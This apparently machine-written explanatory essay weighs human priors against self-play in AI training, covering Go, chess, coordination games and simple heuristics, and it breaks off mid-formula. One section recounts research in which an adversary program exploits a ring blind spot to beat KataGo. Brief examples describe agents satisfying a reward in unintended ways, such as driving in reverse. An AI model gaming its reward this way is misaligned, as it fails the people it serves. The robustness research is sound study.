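# When human priors help or harm AI systems meant to act for people

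## Human priors, self-play and the problem of a human partner

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly act alongside people or on their behalf, such as by driving cars among human drivers, sharing tasks with human teammates and carrying out requests. Developers can train a system on records of what people have done, so that it starts with human habits. They can also give it only the rules of a task and a measure of success, and let it work out how to act, usually by playing a very large number of rounds against copies of itself. Self-taught programs play Go and chess better than any person, but they often cooperate badly with people, even in games where they cooperate very well with their own copies.

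A human prior is anything a system takes from people before or during its own learning, such as example behavior, built-in concepts, text or an assumption about how people act. Whether removing human priors makes a system worse at working with people, or for them, depends on which prior a developer removes and on the kind of situation the system will face.

### Learning from reward and learning from people

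Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The learner, or agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might gain a point for each patch of dirt it removes and lose one for each chair it hits. Nobody shows it a route, so it tries movements, and training makes the ones that led to more points more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When facing a chair leg, the robot might turn left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3.

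According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward signal defines the agent's goal. Training therefore doesn't push the agent toward anything the reward leaves out. For example, a driving agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, 2026).

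Behavioral cloning (BC) works without a reward. A developer collects pairs of situations and actions from people, for instance what a driver saw and how far the driver then turned the wheel, and fits a policy that predicts the action from the situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that the method assumes the person in the recordings acted optimally. If the recorded drivers roll through one stop sign in ten, a good clone will too. A clone's small errors also add up. A slight drift toward the curb puts the car where few recorded drivers ever were, so its next prediction is worse. Cornelisse and colleagues give this as a reason imitation usually needs a lot of human data.

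When a task involves other players, the agent needs somebody to train with. In self-play, the other players are copies of the agent, so they improve at the same rate as it does. For example, two untrained copies of a tic-tac-toe program place their marks at random until one happens to block a row and avoids a loss. Blocking then becomes more common in both copies, and each has to find a better way to win.

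Self-play can start from a policy that already imitates people, or from scratch, which is called tabula rasa ("blank slate") training. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started from a neural network with random parameters and gave it no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. Their employer, DeepMind (2017), had already trained the Go program AlphaGo Zero this way, with only the stones on the board as input.

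Even a learner that starts with no knowledge favors some generalizations over others. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 may expect 16, because each number doubles the one before, or 14, because the steps grow by two. Both answers fit the data, and whatever makes a learner prefer one of them is its inductive bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the idea to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued that agreement with the data is never enough to choose among generalizations. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) draws the same lesson from the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result showing that no learner is good at everything and that each does better on some kinds of problem than on others.

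Tabula rasa training uses no human examples, but it still depends on some choices made by human designers. The Go programs' networks, for example, apply the same pattern detectors at every point of the board. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this suits Go, where the rules are the same everywhere. It suits chess less well, because a pawn's options depend on the row it stands in.

### Three kinds of human prior

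The most familiar kind of human prior is data on human behavior, such as game records, driving logs and written text. Developers can train a model to imitate this behavior, use that model as the starting point for reinforcement learning, or penalize a self-playing agent for straying from the behavior (a KL penalty). The system learns people's conventions from such data, and also their mistakes.

Human concepts can also enter a system through its design. The chess program Stockfish, in the 2016 version that Silver and colleagues describe, scored positions by features that people had devised and weighted, such as pawn structure and king safety. Such concepts direct a system toward what matters in the task, but they contain no information about what a particular opponent or partner will do.

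A model of how people behave supplies that information. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a model to imitate human players, then used it as a simulated teammate so that another agent could learn to work with it. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, propose systems that explicitly represent a person's goals, beliefs and limited time and attention, and use these to predict what the person will do.

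The same recordings of people can be used to train an AI system to copy them or to build a model that predicts them, and the two uses lead to different behavior. Suppose warehouse workers walk through a narrow door without waiting for the robot carts. A cart that copies the workers won't wait either and will hit them, while a cart that predicts the workers will stop and let them pass. No worker demonstrated the second cart's policy. It is a best response to the workers' policy, meaning the policy that earns the most reward against a given fixed partner or opponent.

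We can therefore learn little about one kind of prior from evidence about another. If a chess program improves when its designers delete "king safety", the concept wasn't needed in chess. Whether a delivery robot needs a model of pedestrians is a different question, and the answer depends largely on the type of game.

### Safety against any opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games have a special property. Write x and y for the probabilities with which the two players choose their actions and A for the table of payoffs to the first player. Then

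max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy = V.

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee against the most harmful reply. The right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. The two are equal, and V is the value of the game. Each player therefore has a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the other does, and in principle doesn't need to adapt to the other (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*).

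Rock-paper-scissors shows the strength and limit of this guarantee. A minimax player, who picks each move at random a third of the time, breaks even on average against anyone, including a world expert. But the same player also only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, when playing paper would win every round.

Self-play fits two-player zero-sum games well. If it converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing alone, and in these games every equilibrium policy is a minimax policy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, adds that these equilibria all have the same payoff and are interchangeable, so players from separate training runs can face each other without either doing worse. In some games, however, the policy circles around the equilibrium and only its average over training converges,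 so the last saved version can still be exploited.

In a competitive game, human error doesn't hurt the agent. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a small game tree in which the agent picks a branch expecting 3 points against a perfect opponent, but the human blunders and the agent gets 7. In a cooperative version of the tree, both players receive the same payoff. The agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if its partner plays well, but the human chooses wrongly and both get 1, the worst result available.

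### Many equilibria and no guarantee

Most situations outside board games are cooperative or mixed. Driving is mixed because each driver has their own destination but all must coordinate. When Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 two-player games with random payoffs, very few were close to zero-sum. Garrido-Merchán notes that outside zero-sum games, equilibria need not have equal payoffs or be interchangeable.

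In his example, which is a standard one, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. Going to the opera together gives the first person a payoff of 2 and the second a payoff of 1. Going to football together reverses those payoffs, and going separately gives both people 0. Both joint outings are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each person chooses at random, picking their preferred outing two-thirds of the time. They then miss each other five times in nine, and each gets an average payoff of only 2/3. A learning algorithm reported to have "converged to an equilibrium" could have reached any of the three.

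*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) takes its definition of a convention from the philosopher David Lewis. A convention is a self-sustaining regularity in a group's behavior that solves a coordination problem with more than one solution. Each member benefits from following it only if the others do too.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, observed conventions forming in self-play. They trained ten agents to cross a grid without colliding, and repeated the training 20 times. The agents learned to keep left in some runs and right in others, and an agent did badly when moved from a left-keeping group to a right-keeping one. In another experiment, a speaker had to name one of three landmarks using any of 20 symbols. This allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible languages,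 each of which works equally well for a pair that shares it.

### A game with two conventions

The problem fits into a game with four outcomes. Two players each choose A or B without consulting, and both receive the same payoff.

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent chooses B | 0 | 0.9 |

If self-play starts at random, with both copies choosing A half the time, choosing A earns 0.5 on average and choosing B earns 0.45. Training therefore makes each copy slightly more likely to choose A, which raises the payoff of A for the other copy. This continues until both always choose A and earn 1, the highest score in the game. They would settle on B only if they began by choosing B more than 10 times in 19, or about 53% of the time.

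Now suppose people choose B 95% of the time, perhaps because their parents did. An agent that always chooses A matches them in one round out of twenty and earns 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 per round on average, while one that always chooses B earns 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

| Agent's policy | Average with its own copy | Average with people |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0.05 |
| Always B | 0.9 | 0.855 |

More computing power does not close this gap. Imagine a second population with the same payoffs in which people choose A 95% of the time. Self-play training uses only the rules and the reward, which are the same for both populations, so it must give the wrong answer for one of them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in games involving cooperation, self-play does not guarantee good results with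 humans even with infinite computing power and memory. Their clearest example is language, since agents that invent their own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English.

The usual tests can also miss the problem. Garrido-Merchán recommends using cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, to detect arbitrary conventions. Cross-play would expose the mismatch between the left-keeping and right-keeping drivers. But in the game above, every run that starts near random ends at A, so separately trained agents would score a perfect 1 with one another and still fail with people.

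Clever reasoning about the rewards helps only in special cases. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies cooperation with a partner never met in training. In its example, two strangers must pull the same one of ten levers, nine of them worth 1 and one worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play agree with their copies on a lever worth 1 but fail with anyone else. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one a stranger can single out. The game with A and B has no such clue, because both options are already distinct and reasoning from the rewards alone favors A.

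By contrast, a small amount of information about people is enough. The agent only needs to know whether they choose B more than about 53% of the time, and ten observed choices from this population would show a majority for B in more than 99.9% of samples. Lerer and Peysakhovich found something similar on their grid, where 20 observed actions steered self-play to the right side of the road, though 20 were far too few to clone a competent driver. In a hunting game, observations led agents to a higher-reward convention that ordinary self-play never found. These experiments show that observations can select a convention, but the agents joined groups of other trained programs, so the results don't show how well the method works with inconsistent human partners.

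A fair objection to the example is that A is the better convention, and people might learn it from the machine. Suppose partners adopt the agent's choice, whichever it is, after some number of rounds. Over 100 rounds, an agent that plays A then does better than one that plays B if partners switch within the first 11 rounds, and worse if they take longer. An agent that always plays B would miss this improvement, which is a real drawback of human priors. But people who share a road or a language with millions of others cannot easily change their habits for one machine.

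### What "aligned with a partner" means

An agent can suit its human partner in at least three ways. It can use conventions compatible with the partner's, act in ways the partner can predict, and serve the partner's goals. Collins and colleagues similarly say that a good partner in thought should understand us, be understandable to us, and share enough of our view of the world to give us common ground.

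An agent can have one of these qualities without the others, and skill doesn't guarantee any of them. Fukushima and Puphal compared people with trained agents at Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about cards they cannot see in their own hands. The strongest agents averaged 24.16 points, against 18.52 in a collection of human games, but the agents made far less use of one human convention, in which a player hints about one card to get their partner to play a different one. An agent can also be predictable without being very useful, as a car that stopped at every green light would be.

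Copying people and serving them can also conflict. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. RLHF treats the preferences people express as a guide to what they intend, but the two can differ because people make mistakes and have systematic biases. For example, a travel assistant that learns from a customer's bookings to leave forty minutes for every airport connection will copy that habit even if it sometimes makes the customer miss a flight.

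## Go and chess: learning without human games

The strongest case for removing human priors comes from Go. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, won 100 games to 0 against an earlier program that was trained on them. Go suits learning without human games because it is a two-player zero-sum game, where the minimax guarantee applies.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Silver (2016) explains that the original AlphaGo's developers first trained a network to predict human experts' moves, then used self-play to train it to win instead. In March 2016, a version of this program beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

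### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a four-step loop. It starts with a neural network that receives the current position and the seven before it. The network outputs a probability for each of 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass) and a value v between −1 and 1, which forecasts whether the player to move will lose (−1) or win (1). Its parameters are random at first, so both outputs are useless.

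In the second step, a tree search uses the network to look ahead. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play into the future. At every position along the way, the search picks the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √(N_total) / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average value the search has found after that move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of times the search has tried the move, N_total is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages the result into Q for every move that led there.

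Suppose there are only two moves, X and Y, and c is 1. The network gives X a probability of 0.8 and Y 0.2. After 100 simulations, the search has tried X 80 times, with an average value of 0.10, and Y 20 times, with an average of 0.15. X now scores 0.10 + 0.8 × 10/81, or about 0.20, and Y scores 0.15 + 0.2 × 10/21, or about 0.25. The search therefore tries Y next, although the network gave X four times the probability. If the search ends with 400 tries for X and 1,200 for Y, its recommended probabilities are 0.25 for X and 0.75 for Y.

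In the third step, the program plays a game against itself. For the first 30 moves, it picks each move with probability proportional to the move's count in the search, which gives it a variety of positions to learn from. After that, it plays the move with the highest count. Random noise makes the search try some moves that the network rates poorly. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

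Finally, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + k‖θ‖².

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term penalizes differences between the network's move probabilities p and the search's recommendations π, so in the example above it pushes the probability of Y up from 0.2 toward 0.75. The third term keeps the parameters small, to stop the network from fitting chance patterns in the data. After every 1,000 updates, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

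This loop is a kind of imitation learning in which the network learns to imitate the moves that the program itself chooses by searching. It keeps working because the search plays better than the network that guides it. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the fully trained network reached 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching and 5,185 when it used the search. Human experts also give a network better play to imitate, but unlike the search, they don't improve when the network does.

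### How much the human games mattered

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0 in a match, using 4 specialized chips while the older program used 48.

That score exaggerates the effect of removing human data, because the new program also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues tested the network designs separately, a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and network design but started from human games and kept some hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11 and was rated 327 Elo points higher. Even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the human games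 from that of the hand-made features.

Master started from human examples and still became superhuman, beating top professionals 60–0 in online games. However, it ended up weaker than a program that started without any.

The paper's most informative experiment separates predicting human moves from playing well. The developers trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in a large collection of amateur games, then used professional games to compare it with the self-taught network from the three-day run.

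| | Trained on human games | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting a professional's next move. But with search added to both, the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. According to the paper's table, the self-taught player also predicted the winners of the professionals' games with smaller errors, though the paper's text has the opposite result. A network can be better at predicting moves without being better at judging which side is ahead.

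The self-taught AlphaGo Zero network still predicted almost half of the professionals' moves, so good play and human play overlap a great deal. After three hours of training, it focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do. It later discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually favored variations that nobody had known. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, long chases across the board that human players learn about in their first lessons.

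The developers still gave the program the exact rules of Go, and its training treated rotated and reflected positions as equivalent. But they removed even the rule, used in all earlier programs, that forbade players to fill in the empty points that keep their own stones alive.

AlphaZero also stopped using rotation and reflection, since chess pawns move in only one direction, and applied the same algorithm to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In the final results (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*), it played 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion program Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero.

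AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with roughly 60 million for Stockfish. It learned to protect its king and look after its pawn structure, two concepts that Stockfish's designers had written in by hand, but it gave up pieces for a long-term advantage much more readily than Stockfish did. Training took about nine hours but required a large amount of computation. In the 2017 version, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialized chips just to generate the games.

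### The bitter lesson and the era of experience

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, describes the same pattern across the history of AI, with examples including chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs because it helps right away, but that the gains level off, and search and learning eventually do better because they can use more computing as it gets cheaper. Sutton recommends building in only general methods for making discoveries, not the discoveries people have already made.

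The chess example is less clear than Sutton makes it in his essay. He credits the 1997 defeat of world champion Garry Kasparov to massive search, but Silver and colleagues place the winning program, Deep Blue, among those that scored positions using features designed by grandmasters. Deep Blue won using both human concepts and computing power, and it took another twenty years for a program to do without the concepts.

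The essay also deals mainly with concepts that researchers design into a program, and much less with data on human behavior. The statistical speech recognizers it praises worked without hand-made models of the vocal tract, but they still learned from recordings of people talking. A speech recognizer could hardly learn without such recordings, because the sounds that make up a word are a human convention.

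In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the argument to human data. They expect data good enough to improve strong systems to run out, and they point out that human data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. If an expert scores plans before anyone tries them, the system also can't learn strategies the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton want rewards to measure consequences instead. For example, a cooking assistant would learn from whether people enjoyed the cake rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe.

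"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that an agent trained to reason like people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in objects, and that only experiments could have corrected it. This is a good argument against relying on imitation alone, but it doesn't show that a system should start without human knowledge. The paper's leading example, the mathematics program AlphaProof, began with around 100,000 formal proofs derived from human work and then generated 100 million more by itself.

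Silver and Sutton's proposal also keeps people in charge of the goal. A user might ask to get fitter, and a separate network would turn this into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, then revise the reward if the user was dissatisfied. They write that a small amount of human data could support a large amount of independent learning this way. They acknowledge that such agents would give people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to understand, and that correcting the reward over time doesn't guarantee alignment.

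Silver is trying to put the idea into practice at Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest first funding round ever in Europe, and that it intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Goodwin (2026), a law firm that advised one of the investors, describes the planned system as a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, starting with basic movement. The company had no product in June, when Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reported on its deal for computing power. The funding shows how much investors expect from the approach, but it isn't evidence that the approach works outside games.

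### What Go provides and most tasks don't

AlphaGo Zero's success may not carry over to other tasks, because it depended on Go's exact rules, perfect simulator and undisputed reward. With the rules, the search could compute exactly what position would follow each move. If its games averaged 200 moves, the three-day run needed about 1.6 trillion simulations, too many to carry out with real stones or real people. A computer could also identify the winner of every game.

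Even in Go, defining the reward took some care. Human scoring methods don't give a definite result when a game stops before the borders between territories are settled, so the developers used different scoring rules for training. Defining the reward is much harder for a household robot, since two people in the same house may disagree about what counts as tidy.

Silver and Sutton accept much of this objection. They write that agents trained in simulators did not go on to handle open-ended problems with many unclear rewards. They propose letting agents learn in the real world, where no simulator is needed. Sutton has since cofounded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually in this way. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Oak Lab's founders argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

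That answer removes the need for a simulator but also gives up the speed of self-play. A Go program can lose a million games overnight without harming anyone, while an AI nursing assistant that taught itself would make its early mistakes on patients. Learning in the real world also requires waiting for the results of each action, as Silver and Sutton themselves note about drug trials.

Tasks that involve other people are also harder to simulate. The rules of Go are enough to simulate a game, but the rules of the road don't determine what other drivers will do. A realistic traffic simulator therefore needs a model of how people behave, and that model is itself a human prior.

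### What a superhuman player is worth to people

Most chess players will never need a program that can beat Stockfish. They may want an opponent at their own level, a partner or a teacher, and each of these roles requires some knowledge of how people play.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), Reid McIlroy-Young, Siddhartha Sen and colleagues described a chess engine they built called Maia. They trained an AlphaZero-style network to predict the moves people made in online games. They made nine versions, one for each band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each chose its moves without search.

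Maia predicted human moves with an accuracy of a little over 52% at best. Its lowest accuracy was about 46%, when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. That was as good as the best result that Stockfish or Leela, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, achieved at any level. Strong engines play differently from average players, not just better, so weakening an engine doesn't make it play like an average person. An engine limited to shallow search may defend perfectly for ten moves and then give away a rook for no reason a person would recognize.

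Search makes Maia stronger but tends to make its moves less human. Researchers showed in chess and Go that a KL penalty can prevent this loss, then developed the method for Diplomacy. Other successors have focused on predicting people more closely. *Maia-2* (2024), by Zhenwei Tang and colleagues, replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings into account, so that its predictions change smoothly as a player improves. In *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), Tang and colleagues adapted the approach to individual players using as few as 20 of their games, compared with about 5,000 in earlier work.

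Predicting a weaker player's moves is different from helping that player. Karim Hamade and colleagues tested help directly in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) with two forms of team chess. In the first, a strong engine and a weak partner share a side, and chance decides which of them makes each move. In the second, one partner names a type of piece and the other decides where to move it. A version of Maia stood in for the weak human player.

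Engines adapted to this partner did better in the team games than a standard AlphaZero-style engine, even though they were weaker at ordinary chess. Strength could be a handicap here because a strong engine may sacrifice a piece in a line that wins only if the next five moves are exact. If a novice has to make two of those moves, the team will probably lose the piece for nothing.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about helping real people, because the partner was a program. The other team had a weak player too, so an engine could have gained by setting traps for that player rather than helping its own partner.

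Learning without human games has its clearest benefit in teaching, because a teacher who knows only what the student knows has nothing to offer. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues looked for new ideas by searching AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was characteristic of AlphaZero's games rather than human games and another network could learn it from examples.

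Four top grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often the second time. There were only four participants, and practice could explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that a program trained without human games can discover things that people can learn. AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to form ideas that people could follow, so the researchers had to do a lot of work to find the teachable ones.

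### How people beat superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that a program trained mainly by self-play can reach superhuman strength and still lack the safety against any opponent that a minimax strategy would guarantee. The researchers attacked KataGo, a strong open-source Go program that learns mainly by self-play. They trained a second program, the adversary, to find a best response to a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the adversary.

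In the most effective attack, the adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo behaves as though the ring were safe until it is too late. Searching further ahead doesn't reliably help. The adversary could still beat KataGo even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, over 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in training. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned the technique and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

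The minimax guarantee holds for a player that has found the equilibrium, and training on a finite number of games only approximates it. Copies of KataGo rarely made rings of connected stones when playing each other, so self-play seldom corrected the network's mistakes about them. The search couldn't correct these mistakes either, because it used the same network to judge the positions it reached.

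KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defense by training the adversary further against the improved program. No professional could hope to beat KataGo's May 2024 version in normal play, but the new adversary won 56% of its games against it, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. The defense had still helped, since the original attack had succeeded far more often.

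The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and defense, and a network design without the local pattern detectors that Go programs normally use. Newly trained adversaries beat both, mostly with variations on the same ring, so the weakness doesn't seem to come only from the inductive bias of the usual network. A human player who knows the trick can count the ring's remaining free points and see that it is in danger. This is a basic Go skill, but the program had not reliably learned it from millions of games of self-play.

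## Prediction from little data: when simple human rules beat complex models

AlphaGo Zero could produce as much data as it needed by playing against itself. People who make predictions outside games usually can't. A doctor may be unable to find a thousand more patients with a rare disease, and an investor can't rerun the last century to see how the same shares might have done. When data is this scarce, a simple rule of thumb, or heuristic, can predict better than a statistical model that uses all the available information.

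A heuristic is a human prior when a designer bases it on how people decide. Unlike in Go, such a prior often makes predictions more accurate when data is scarce, at least until there is enough data to do without it.

### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Economists traditionally assumed that a rational person weighs every option by the probability and value of its outcomes, then picks the best one. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, objected that real people lack the time, knowledge and computing power to do this. His alternative, bounded rationality, describes how people decide within those limits.

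Simon proposed that people "satisfice", meaning that they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. For example, someone who wants a two-bedroom apartment for under $1,500 a month signs for the first one they find. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) points out that people can also adjust the standard with experience. The renter might raise the limit to $1,700 after twenty disappointing visits.

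Simon compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors whose blades are the mind's computing ability and the structure of the environment. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, complain that psychologists had studied only the first blade. Starting in the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran many experiments in which people's heuristics led them to break the laws of logic or probability. Researchers came to believe that heuristics sacrifice accuracy to save effort.

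Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd, Daniel Goldstein and their colleagues argue that a decision rule is good or bad relative to the environment in which someone uses it, a view they call ecological rationality. Taking the first adequate apartment makes sense in a city where apartments are rented within hours, but less sense in a town where they stay empty for months and the renter could easily visit them all.

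### Two rules for comparing cities

Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who doesn't know can use the recognition heuristic. If they have heard of only one of the two, and the cities they have heard of tend to be larger, they choose the city they recognize.

When people recognize only one of two cities, they can guess that it is the larger one. This rule often works because people talk and write more about large cities. Gigerenzer and Goldstein surveyed 26 students in Chicago and found that the German cities they recognized were larger than the ones they didn't in about 80% of comparisons. Suppose a student recognizes half the cities and knows nothing else about them. In about half of all pairs, the student recognizes exactly one city, picks it, and is right 80% of the time. In the other half the student guesses, so the overall score is 0.5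 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%. A student who recognized every city but knew nothing else would guess every time and score 50%.

The rule fails when a place is famous for something other than its size, such as a village where a battle took place. The evidence from other fields is also mixed. Collins's review of Gigerenzer and Todd's *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* describes an experiment in which most portfolios of shares in companies that people recognized beat the market. The portfolio of American shares that Americans recognized did not. The researchers also ran the test only once, while share prices were rising.

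When a person recognizes both cities, they can use a rule called take-the-best. It relies on cues, which are facts that tend to go with a larger population:

1. Rank the cues by validity, which is R / (R + W). R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong answers that the cue gives by itself, counting only pairs in which one city has the feature and the other doesn't.
2. Check the highest-ranked cue for both cities. If only one city has the feature, choose that city and stop.
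3. Otherwise go on to the next cue, and guess if there are none left.

Being the national capital has a validity of 1.00, having hosted an exposition 0.91, and having a soccer team in the top league 0.87. Suppose neither city is the capital or has hosted an exposition, but city A has a top-league team and city B doesn't. Take-the-best chooses A, even if B has a university, a long-distance rail stop and a state government, because it never checks those cues. Another heuristic, tallying, counts the cues in favor of each city and in that case would choose B by three to one.

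Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who knew different amounts about the 83 largest German cities and had them judge which city in every pair was larger. The simple rule take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time on average. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, was right 65.7% of the time, although it used every known fact and calculated its weights from the true populations. Take-the-best looked up about 6 of a possible 20 facts per pair.

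### Fitting the past and predicting the future

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a larger comparison of the methods on 20 real datasets. The datasets covered subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school dropout rates, and each had between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. Each method learned from a random half of the objects and then made predictions about the other half (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008, *One-Reason Decision Making*).

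In a dataset on homelessness in 50 American cities, the most valid cue was rent control. Los Angeles had rent control and Chicago didn't, so take-the-best correctly predicts that Los Angeles had the higher rate (10,526 homeless people per million residents against 6,618). New York also had rent control, so take-the-best wrongly predicts that its rate (5,024) was higher than Chicago's.

Multiple regression estimates a weight for every cue, allowing for overlap between cues, and adds up the weighted cues. Across the 20 datasets, it fitted the training half best. On the half that the methods had not seen, take-the-best was more accurate on average than either regression or tallying, even though it looked up only 2.4 cues per decision and the other two used 7.7. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking audiences of decision theorists to predict the outcome. The experienced ones expected take-the-best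 to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and nobody expected it to win.

A Bayesian network, a stronger method than regression, beat take-the-best by less than three percentage points on average, but it took days of computing to estimate the important dependencies between cues. The researchers had also split numerical cues at the median, so a city just above the median poverty rate counted the same as the poorest city. This removed details that a more flexible method might have used.

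Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, Frugal, and Rational*, tested take-the-best on German cities against standard learning methods, including a neural network and a decision tree. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the training set contained up to 40% of the cities, but lost with larger training sets. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that the test included the cities used for training, which favors methods that memorize. When Brighton repeated the comparison with separate test cities, take-the-best won at every sample size, and he found similar results in most of the 20 datasets. This reply doesn't answer Chater and colleagues' other point, that outperforming other methods doesn't explain why a rule works, and that explaining it still requires probability theory and a description of the environment.

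### Why ignoring data can help

Statistics offers an explanation. A method's expected squared error is the sum of three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the difference between the truth and a method's average answer over many possible samples. Variance measures how much the answer changes from one sample to another. Noise is variation that no method could predict. A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, so it has little bias, but it also fits accidents in its sample, which raises its variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton show this with a year of daily temperatures in London. When fitted to 30 of those days, a curve with many bends passed closer to them than a smoother curve did, but it was further off on the rest of the year.

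A prior guess can reduce variance in the same way as a simpler curve. Suppose a commuter wants to know how late a bus runs on average. The true answer is θ = 6 minutes, and individual delays have a variance of σ² = 4. A neighbor guesses m = 5. The commuter times n rides, takes their average, and mixes in the neighbor's guess with weight w:

estimate = w × guess + (1 − w) × average.

The guess is off by θ − m, so mixing it in produces a bias of w(θ − m). The average has a variance of σ²/n, and giving it less weight reduces this to (1 − w)²σ²/n. The expected squared error is therefore

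w²(θ − m)² + (1 − w)²σ²/n.

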